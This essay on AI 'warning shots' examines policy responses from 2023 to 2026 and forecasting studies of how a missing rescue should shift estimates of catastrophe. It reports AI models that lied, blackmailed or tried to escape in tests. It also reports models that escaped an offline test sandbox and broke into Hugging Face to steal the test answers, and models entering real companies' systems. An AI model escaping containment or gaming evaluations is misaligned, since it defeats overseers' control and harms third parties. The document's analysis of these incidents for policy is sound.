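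A cyberattack on critical infrastructure is the warning shot easiest to attribute to AI, and it is quite likely to happen. People would feel it viscerally if it disrupted daily life, as the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did when it caused fuel shortages in the United States. But people have grown used to cyberattacks, and the natural response is to buy AI for defence. The paper concludes that it is quite plausible no warning shot will produce an appropriate response, so nobody should wait for one.

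A similar argument appears in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes the reaction to AI models that lied, blackmailed or tried to escape in tests as "a collective shrug". COVID-19 did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic. The page also gives a partial counterexample, the September 11 attacks. The United States responded by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had already prepared one.

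The LessWrong writers themselves raise the best reply: effective governance might come through many small steps instead of one large shock. Suppose a rescue takes five steps, and that warning shots and other pressures produce an average of one step a year. If no steps have been taken, the chance of completing all five within three years is 18%. If two have been taken, it is 58%. An observer who records only whether a full rescue has arrived would not see this difference. The reply is much weaker if time is short. With two steps taken and one year left, the chance is 8%.

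### The record since 2023

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, as Brookings recounts, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the leading labs did not pause.

The first government measures did not last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required frontier AI companies to share safety test results with the US government. The Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025 as part of a hands-off policy that Kahn and Forlini (2026) describe in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. The first international summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was about safety, and the next, in Seoul, largely was too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes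 a shift towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty at the meetings in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. It also describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

The EU's AI Act moved backwards in one respect when an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay matters less for preventing catastrophe than it may seem.

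Three American states made progress. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

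Meanwhile the incidents were getting worse. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. According to the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a Chinese state group had automated 80–90% of the operation, and Washington's main response was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. The essay also describes two later incidents. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In July a security firm described JadePuffer, apparently the first ransomware attacker automated from start to finish, and hardly anyone outside the specialist press noticed.

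The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, alarmed security officials and bank regulators, and the US government did respond. In early June President Trump signed an order that invited labs to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Within days the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. It relented about two weeks later, after the company strengthened its safeguards.

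On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

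Other companies then checked their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case by September and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Meta reported an incident in August. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported that Google's model had also entered the real systems of three companies.

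Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already released a draft bill in June, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A bill to let the government shut down risky models was unveiled the same week (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

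Progress then slowed. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described this as unusual agreement between the parties. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Liu (2026), who attended a Senate hearing on 30 September, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. By 4 December, there were three major proposals for regulating frontier AI but still no law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

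### Three scores for one record

This table scores the record three ways. The plain score is one reasonable attempt. The hopeful reader counts an event as a chance only if it was big enough to force a decision, and gives credit for any useful measure. The pessimistic reader counts every alarming event as a chance, and gives credit only for measures that would stop a dangerous model.

| Date | Event | Plain score | Hopeful | Pessimistic |
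|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar–May 2023 | Calls for a pause and for action on extinction risk | Missed | Nothing | Missed |
| Oct 2023–Jan 2025 | US order on sharing safety tests, then its repeal | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |
| Nov 2023–Feb 2026 | Summits turn from safety to investment | Reversed | Partial | Reversed |
| Nov 2025 | Hacking campaign run mostly by AI | Missed | Nothing | Missed |
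| Dec 2025–Feb 2026 | Break-ins at nine Mexican agencies | Missed | Nothing | Missed |
| Jan 2026–Jan 2027 | California, New York and Illinois laws | Partial | Partial | Nothing |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Alarm over Mythos leads to voluntary testing | Partial | Partial | Missed |
| June 2026 | US forces two models off the market for about two weeks | Reversed | Partial | Reversed |
| July 2026 | Fully automated ransomware | Nothing | Nothing | Missed |
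| July 2026 | EU postpones high-risk duties | Reversed | Partial | Reversed |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Companies disclose break-ins during tests | Too early | Too early | Missed |
| Jun–Dec 2026 | Bills in Congress, none passed | Too early | Too early | Nothing |

The pessimist counts six missed chances, so the 1/(k + 2) rule gives the next one a 1 in 8 chance of success. The plain score has three outright misses, and the alarm over Mythos makes a fourth if only an adequate response counts as success. Four misses give 1 in 6. The hopeful reader counts no misses and one success, the response to Mythos, which gives 2 in 3. The readers agree on almost every fact, and each could defend their scores.

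Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a warning shot. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* notes that some people include any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while others require a disaster such as mass death. There have been no warning shots under the narrow definition, so p is still 1/2, but there may have been far more than six under the broad one. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. Governments could not respond to incidents they never heard about, so these count more against the company's readiness to act than against governments'.

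The pessimist's weakest claim is that the break-ins during tests count as a miss. Less than five months had passed by early December, and even the quick response to vinyl chloride depended on an existing law. Suppose only a fifth of adequate responses come this soon. Then, starting from the uniform prior, the absence of a response so far would lower p from 50% to 48%, while a definite miss would lower it to 33%. The chance that these incidents will still bring an adequate response would be 44%. The hopeful reader should set a date now, perhaps the end of 2027, after which they will count the incidents as a miss.

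There is reason to think these incidents had better prospects than the earlier ones. On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its data. By September, senators of both parties were also demanding information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the story drew attention partly because it resembled science fiction and partly because the labs stressed its importance. By contrast, a similar escape by Mythos in April had appeared deep inside a 244-page document. If presentation matters this much, the earlier misses are weaker evidence of how officials respond to an incident they understand.

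The evidence that the test break-ins caused a backlash is weaker. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open AI tools for defence. Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused to help. Lawfare describes a pattern in which warnings about AI's dangers also advertise its power. Both reactions fit the LessWrong analysis, which predicted that cyber incidents would increase demand for AI.

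### Do partial measures help or use up the pressure?

The hopeful reader's score depends on partial measures leading to stronger ones. In the earlier example, catastrophe has a rate of 5% a year and a full rescue has a rate of 10%, so catastrophe comes first with probability one third. Suppose a weak law lowers the rate of catastrophe to 4%. If it has no other effect, the probability falls to 29%. If it also builds momentum and raises the rate of rescue to 15%, the probability falls to 21%. But if politicians feel they have dealt with AI and the rate of rescue drops to 5%, the probability rises to 44%. The law does more harm than good if it pushes the rate of rescue below 8%.

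A partial measure can lead to stronger ones or reduce the pressure for them. Countries made the Montreal Protocol stricter through regular revisions, but earlier bans on CFCs in spray cans had removed much of the urgency to protect the ozone layer.

The state laws may show less momentum than they seem to. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois added audits, but some of this may come from a common cause rather than from one state following another. New York's legislature had passed its bill before California's governor signed SB 53. Copying can also spread a weakness. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test meant to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of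 catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in arguably fits none of these categories, so OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it.

A weak federal law could do more harm than good by blocking stronger state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. By December, according to Transformer, none of the three major proposals would override stronger state laws. Each would let the government block dangerous models, though the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The proposals had become stronger in six months, which is a reason for hope, but they won't protect anyone until they pass.

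The June executive order is harder to judge. Officials can learn to test models under a voluntary scheme, and Kahn and Forlini report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested making a similar scheme mandatory once the tests prove reliable. But companies can also cite a voluntary scheme as a reason not to have a mandatory one. The brief withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that the government could stop a release, but the government used export controls to do it, which Congress did not design for this purpose.

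Both readers can forecast whether legislators will close the gap in the incident definition. A summary of the FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists loss of control as a reportable incident in its own right, so legislators already have wording they could use. Suppose someone thinks partial measures are equally likely to build momentum or use up the pressure. They give legislators a 60% chance of closing the gap in 2027 if there is momentum and 20% if there is not. If the gap closes, their probability of momentum should rise from 50% to 75%. If the gap is still open at the end of the year, that probability should fall to 33%.

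## What forecasters say a missing rescue would mean

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has persuaded a few dozen to write down in advance what would change their minds about AI, something people rarely do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 22 people who spent April and May 2023 arguing about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The participants also looked for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their estimates.

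Eleven of the participants were concerned about AI, most of them safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of the eleven. The other eleven participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions that usually resolve within a year or two. A catastrophe meant that by 2100 AI had caused human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than the catastrophe most of the AI debate is about, because a permanent loss of control that left billions alive would not count.

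After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, mainly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments, and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response to AI from policymakers and the public, who were then reacting to GPT-4.

One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because the people who mattered were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and deciding that at least the EU and the US were somewhat likely to pass something that meaningfully reduced the risk.

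### What they should think if the response stalls

No rescue had arrived by May 2023. These three people had lowered their estimates because they saw signs that one might be coming. If it doesn't come, they have to raise their estimates part of the way back. How far depends on what each original estimate already included.

Suppose the participant who halved their estimate put the chance of catastrophe at 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one. An estimate of 60% then implies a one in six chance of a slowdown, and 30% implies two in three. The odds of a slowdown have risen from 1:5 to 2:1, a tenfold change. To justify that change, the news of those two months would have to be ten times as likely in a world heading for a slowdown as in any other. A public statement and a change of mood are probably not such strong evidence, although the participant said they were only part of the reason.

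If a slowdown then became impossible, this person should raise their estimate of catastrophe to 70%. That is higher than their original 60%, which already allowed for some chance of a slowdown. If a slowdown has merely failed to appear, the estimate should rise less. Suppose that a slowdown, if one is coming at all, has a hazard rate of 20% a year. Three and a half years without one would lower its probability from 67% to 50% and raise the catastrophe estimate from 30% to 40%. Someone still at 30% in late 2026 would need other good news to explain it.

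By contrast, the participant who went from 21% to 18% said they had not really included regulation in their original model, so 21% was roughly their estimate for a world without it. If regulation never comes, they should return to about 21%, but no higher. It is harder to say whether it has come, because "meaningfully reduces risk" is vague enough that the record since 2023 could receive any of the three scores.

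### How much a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a good question. A concerned person starts with an estimate of 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would cut it to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The event would lower the estimate by about 19 points, while its absence raises it by less than 5. The fall would be four times as large as the rise because the event was four times as likely not to happen as to happen.

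The example was not arbitrary. It carries about as much information as the best question in the study did for the typical concerned participant. The institute measures this with a quantity called value of information, which is the average distance that an answer would move somebody's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. If p is the present estimate and q the new one, the distance is

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

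The most informative question is whether the catastrophe happens, since the answer moves the estimate to 0% or 100%. Asking whether the invented event happens is about 5% as informative. Roughly five sixths of that value comes from the one in five chance that the event happens, and the rest comes from the much likelier outcome that it doesn't. So a question can be well worth asking even if its most likely answer would barely change the estimate.

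The rise to 29.7% also applies only once the full period has passed without the event. If the event could come at any time between spring 2023 and 2030 at a steady rate, the person's estimate should be about 27% halfway through, which is roughly now. The other half of the rise should come gradually over the remaining years if the event still doesn't happen.

### Answers about particular rescues

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions, and the participants made forecasts on several dozen. Seven of these concern something like a rescue. For each group, the table gives the median chance that the event happens by 2030 and the median catastrophe estimate if it does and if it doesn't. Luke Muehlhauser, whose proposals are in the sixth row, worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy.

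| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | If it happens | If not | Sceptics: chance | If it happens | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of six months or more | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Theoretical solution to alignment that experts accept | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
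| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| New AI regulation | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| Muehlhauser's policy proposals | 65% | 20% | 22.9% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The researchers calculated the figures in the "if not" columns from people's other answers. They asked for each person's overall estimate, the chance of the event, and their estimate if it happened, then used the averaging rule to work out the estimate if it didn't. For example, someone at 21% who gives Muehlhauser's proposals a 65% chance of passing, and would go to 20% if they passed, has to go to 22.9% if they fail. People might have given quite different figures if asked directly what their estimate would be after a decade without a pause.

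Each cell is also a separate median, and the person in the middle changes from cell to cell. Sometimes the medians could not all be one person's consistent forecasts. In a ten-minute forecast on whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI, the concerned group's medians were 20% if evaluators found them and 12% if they didn't. The group had started at 25%, but one person's starting figure should fall between the other two. The table is a reasonable guide to which rescues people cared about, but it doesn't reliably show how many points a particular person should add.

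With that caution, the lack of a pause should raise the concerned group's risk estimate by less than a percentage point. A pause would have cut the estimate by more than half, but the group gave it only a 5% chance. Anyone who has become much more pessimistic since 2023 because no pause happened must have thought a pause far more likely than this group did.

The largest rise comes from the question of whether at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah would say that their own catastrophe estimates had halved. A participant the report calls Riley started at 30%, gave this a 20% chance, and would go to 15% if it happened and 33.8% if it didn't. Riley's estimate would presumably fall because the researchers would probably have a good reason for lowering theirs, such as real progress on alignment. The question is also a convenient way to ask about rescues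 nobody has named, since the researchers would react to those too.

The same question was uninformative for most sceptics. They did not find these researchers' reasoning persuasive in 2023 and saw no reason to follow it in 2030. The question they found most informative was whether other superforecasters would become more worried.

The concerned group expected a surprising amount of government action. They gave compulsory testing in the US an 80% chance by 2030, against the sceptics' 10%, and also gave better odds to Muehlhauser's proposals and an international body. So if governments do nothing, the people most afraid of catastrophe should often be more surprised than the sceptics. As of December 2026, the US has only a voluntary testing scheme, but that is not yet much of a surprise even for someone who expected compulsory testing with 80% confidence. At a steady rate, an 80% chance by 2030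 leaves a 45% chance that nothing will have happened by the halfway point.

But the typical concerned participant also said that compulsory testing would not change their estimate. For an event this likely, each point that its happening would take off the estimate implies that its not happening should add four. By answering "no change", they implied that the absence of a testing law should not raise their estimate either. Someone who gave that answer in 2023 and now treats the missing law as a disaster has changed their view of testing as well as of governments.

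Rosenberg and colleagues noticed a related problem. Concerned participants often expected to learn little from particular policies, yet a few changed their estimates a great deal during the study because of policy news. In the report's words, these "seem inconsistent". They may be partly compatible, because one law may do little, while a sudden rise in official attention makes many laws and agreements more likely at once. If so, we would also learn little from the absence of a single law, but a lot from a general loss of official interest. The study cannot test this, because the researchers never asked participants how they would react if several events all happened or all failed to happen. Adding up the rises in the table would count the same disappointment several times.

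The sceptics were also counting on a response, more than their tiny risk estimates suggest. They gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people will have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, because of coordinated decisions, high costs or something else. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. One sceptic argued that AI experts underestimate how extensive guardrails will be and how much even imperfect ones can help. If no new regulation appears, the sceptics' medians imply that the risk rises by about a sixth, from 0.12% to 0.14%, which is proportionally similar to the concerned group's increase.

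### When silence is good news

Both groups also forecast bad events. The question that would most reduce their disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The concerned group gave this a median chance of 25% and the sceptics 1%. If it doesn't happen, the concerned group's median falls to 22.8%, because years would have passed without abilities many of them expected.

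The two groups would still disagree, however. One pair of participants started 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned person becoming less worried after a quiet period.

A decade without a rescue could therefore raise a concerned person's risk estimate, but the estimate could also fall if the feared abilities did not appear. For somebody with these medians, evaluations that found no such abilities would lower the estimate by more than twice as much as a missing pause would raise it. The 2026 break-ins by AI models make such findings look less likely than they did in 2023. The break-ins don't settle the question, because an evaluator would have to conclude that models can do all three things outside a controlled setting.

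### Asking experts which events matter

For the institute's second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters. The interviewers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events would substantially change that estimate. An expert might name one event by 2030, another by 2050 if the first had happened, and a third by 2070. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

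Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each question. The team then chose a shortlist and asked the forecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. On average, the interview questions for 2030 were nine times as informative to these forecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Eleven concerned experts also answered a few questions each. The two studies aren't independent, since all eight superforecasters had taken part in the 2023 debates and the experts came from the same recruitment list.

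Several experts had named a missing rescue as their warning sign. One proposed "no progress on AI discourse/regulation by 2030". Another proposed that by 2040 the world would not have responded to powerful AI with adequate regulation, and a third that the alignment research plans of 2022 would have achieved very little. None of these reached the main survey. The team never finished writing the 2040 question, and the 2030 one shows how hard it is to define a missing rescue. It became a test of whether private investment in AI was large and growing and the public in most countries had not yet turned heavily against AI, so the answer could still be "no progress" after a government passed a very strict law.

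The survey did include one question about a missing rescue, which was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070. Aligned AGI here means a highly capable system that safety researchers also believe is aligned. For the experts, this was the most informative question in the survey, scoring about 15% of the maximum. They gave a 46% chance that there would be no aligned AGI by 2070, and on average that outcome would multiply their extinction estimates by 1.5. An expert who started at 17% and gave these answers would move to about 25% if aligned AGI had not arrived by then and about 10% if it had.

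The same absence would multiply the superforecasters' estimate by 0.8, making them less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have pictured a world with no AGI of any kind, and so no danger to be rescued from. A missing technical solution is bad news only if the danger has arrived. Another question included that danger by describing a world in which AI spending is high, experts agree that alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention. That combination would multiply the experts' estimates by 4.2 on average.

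### The two meanings of a warning shot

The experts often described the accident and people's response to it together. One described a disaster that led the US, China and others to coordinate closely on alignment. Another described AI shutting large numbers of people out of some important part of life, followed by a feeble response. Both called their event a warning shot, but the second would be a missed chance rather than a rescue.

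The response matters because a warning shot is evidence about how dangerous AI is, and it may also change what people do. The evidence can raise an estimate of catastrophe while the response lowers it. Suppose a concerned person thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is dangerous, and that dangerous AI would end in catastrophe half the time. Their estimate of catastrophe is then 20%. Suppose also that a deadly accident is four times as likely if AI is dangerous. After one, the chance that AI is dangerous rises to 73%. If nobody responds, the catastrophe estimate rises to 36%. If the accident provokes a response that cuts the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI to 20%, the estimate becomes about 15%, which is below the original 20%.

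A sceptic might agree with all of this but start with only a 1% chance that AI is dangerous. Their estimate of catastrophe is then 0.5%, and it rises to about 0.8% after the accident and the same good response. So one accident can make the concerned person less worried and the sceptic more worried, even though they agree about how governments would react. The concerned person already believed in the danger, so they learn mostly about the response, while the sceptic has to take the danger seriously for the first time.

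Rosenberg and colleagues found this pattern when they asked about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the concerned group's median forecast was 17% if this happened and 23.4% if it didn't. The sceptics' median was 1.3% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. For many concerned people, then, the absence of escalating disasters would be slightly bad news, because nothing would have forced a response.

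That finding is shaky. When participants had only ten minutes to answer the same question, the concerned group's median after the disasters was 37%, which made the disasters bad news, whereas with an hour they were good news. Even with an hour, one concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe after such events at 90% and another put it at 6%. The median doesn't show how much participants disagreed about whether governments would use the opportunity.

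In the second study, the most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would keep many people from using their money, voting, travelling or going online. It came from the expert who had imagined a feeble response, but the final question left the response out. If this happened, the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction would rise by a factor of 1.9 on average, and the superforecasters' by a factor of about 13. Nearly all of the second figure comes from one superforecaster, whose estimate went from 0.1% to 10%. Of the other seven, three would keep the same estimate and one would lower it.

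In one question for 2050, AI kills more than a million people without anyone intending it, and a panel of experts then finds that the world has reduced the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. That would be a very clear case of the hoped-for response failing to happen. It would multiply the superforecasters' estimates by about 23 on average, though again one strong opinion accounts for much of that average. The forecasters gave it an average chance of 6%. No one person could consistently hold both averages, because an event with a 6% chance can multiply an estimate by at most about 17.

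The passage of a strict AI law can also be read in two ways, since a government might pass one because it has become wiser or because something frightening has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants took this into account, so an estimate "if the law passes" describes the whole world in which it passes and not just the effect of the law. The absence of a law can then be mildly reassuring if the reason is that nothing went wrong, but that explanation is much less plausible after the incidents of 2026. One participant saw a similar ambiguity in METR's tests and said that finding dangerous abilities would make it "more likely that there is an adequate policy response" while also shortening the time left.

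### Changes of mind on record

These are mostly forecasts of how people would change their minds, and there is much less evidence of how they actually do. The three concerned participants who cited policy in 2023 were reacting to signs of a rescue. In neither study did anyone who explained a change cite a rescue that failed to come. The nearest recorded example is the pessimist in the 2023 LessWrong exchange, whose best futures were no longer possible.

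McCaslin and colleagues surveyed seven superforecasters in mid-2023 and again in the first half of 2024. One raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five kept theirs the same. Both of the raised estimates at least quadrupled, but a consistent forecaster can give up to a one in four chance of their estimate ever doing that, and two in seven is close to one in four. The researchers could not tell whether the news had caused the changes or whether working through sixteen detailed scenarios had made people more worried.

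The forecasters judged every combination of four bad developments, including AI causing the deaths of a million people and a panel of experts concluding that somebody could make extinction-level germs fairly cheaply. Their average risk estimate would rise about elevenfold if all four happened and fall to about a third of its starting value if none did. They expected to be much safer after decades without disasters, but nobody asked them what they would expect if those decades also brought no new protection.

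Some of the participants' broader forecasts have already proved too slow. In the institute's 2022 tournament, from which it recruited the sceptics, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. Models reached that standard in July 2025. The sceptics were reassured in large part because they thought AI would not displace humans as the main force shaping the future for centuries. Their median date was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. A sceptic who now expects that sooner should be more worried, even if their view of governments has not changed.

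There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately several decades ahead, or that people know how they would react to events they have only imagined. Researchers in both studies admit that they themselves found conditional forecasts hard to make. Some forecasters gave answers that contradicted each other. For example, a person might put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but also give some event a 50% chance of happening and catastrophe a 30% chance if it does, which implies an overall chance of at least 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded thirteen incoherent answers, about 2% of the total.

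Only four to eight people answered each question in the second study's main survey, so one person could determine which question ranked first. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers also chose people for their strong and opposite views, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers or forecasters in general think.

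McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same people for new estimates as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether their estimates change as much as they said they would. That would be a proper test, but it would come too late for anyone whose deadline is 2027 or 2028. Those people would need questions that resolve within months, and would have to write down now how worried they will be under each outcome, including if nothing happens.
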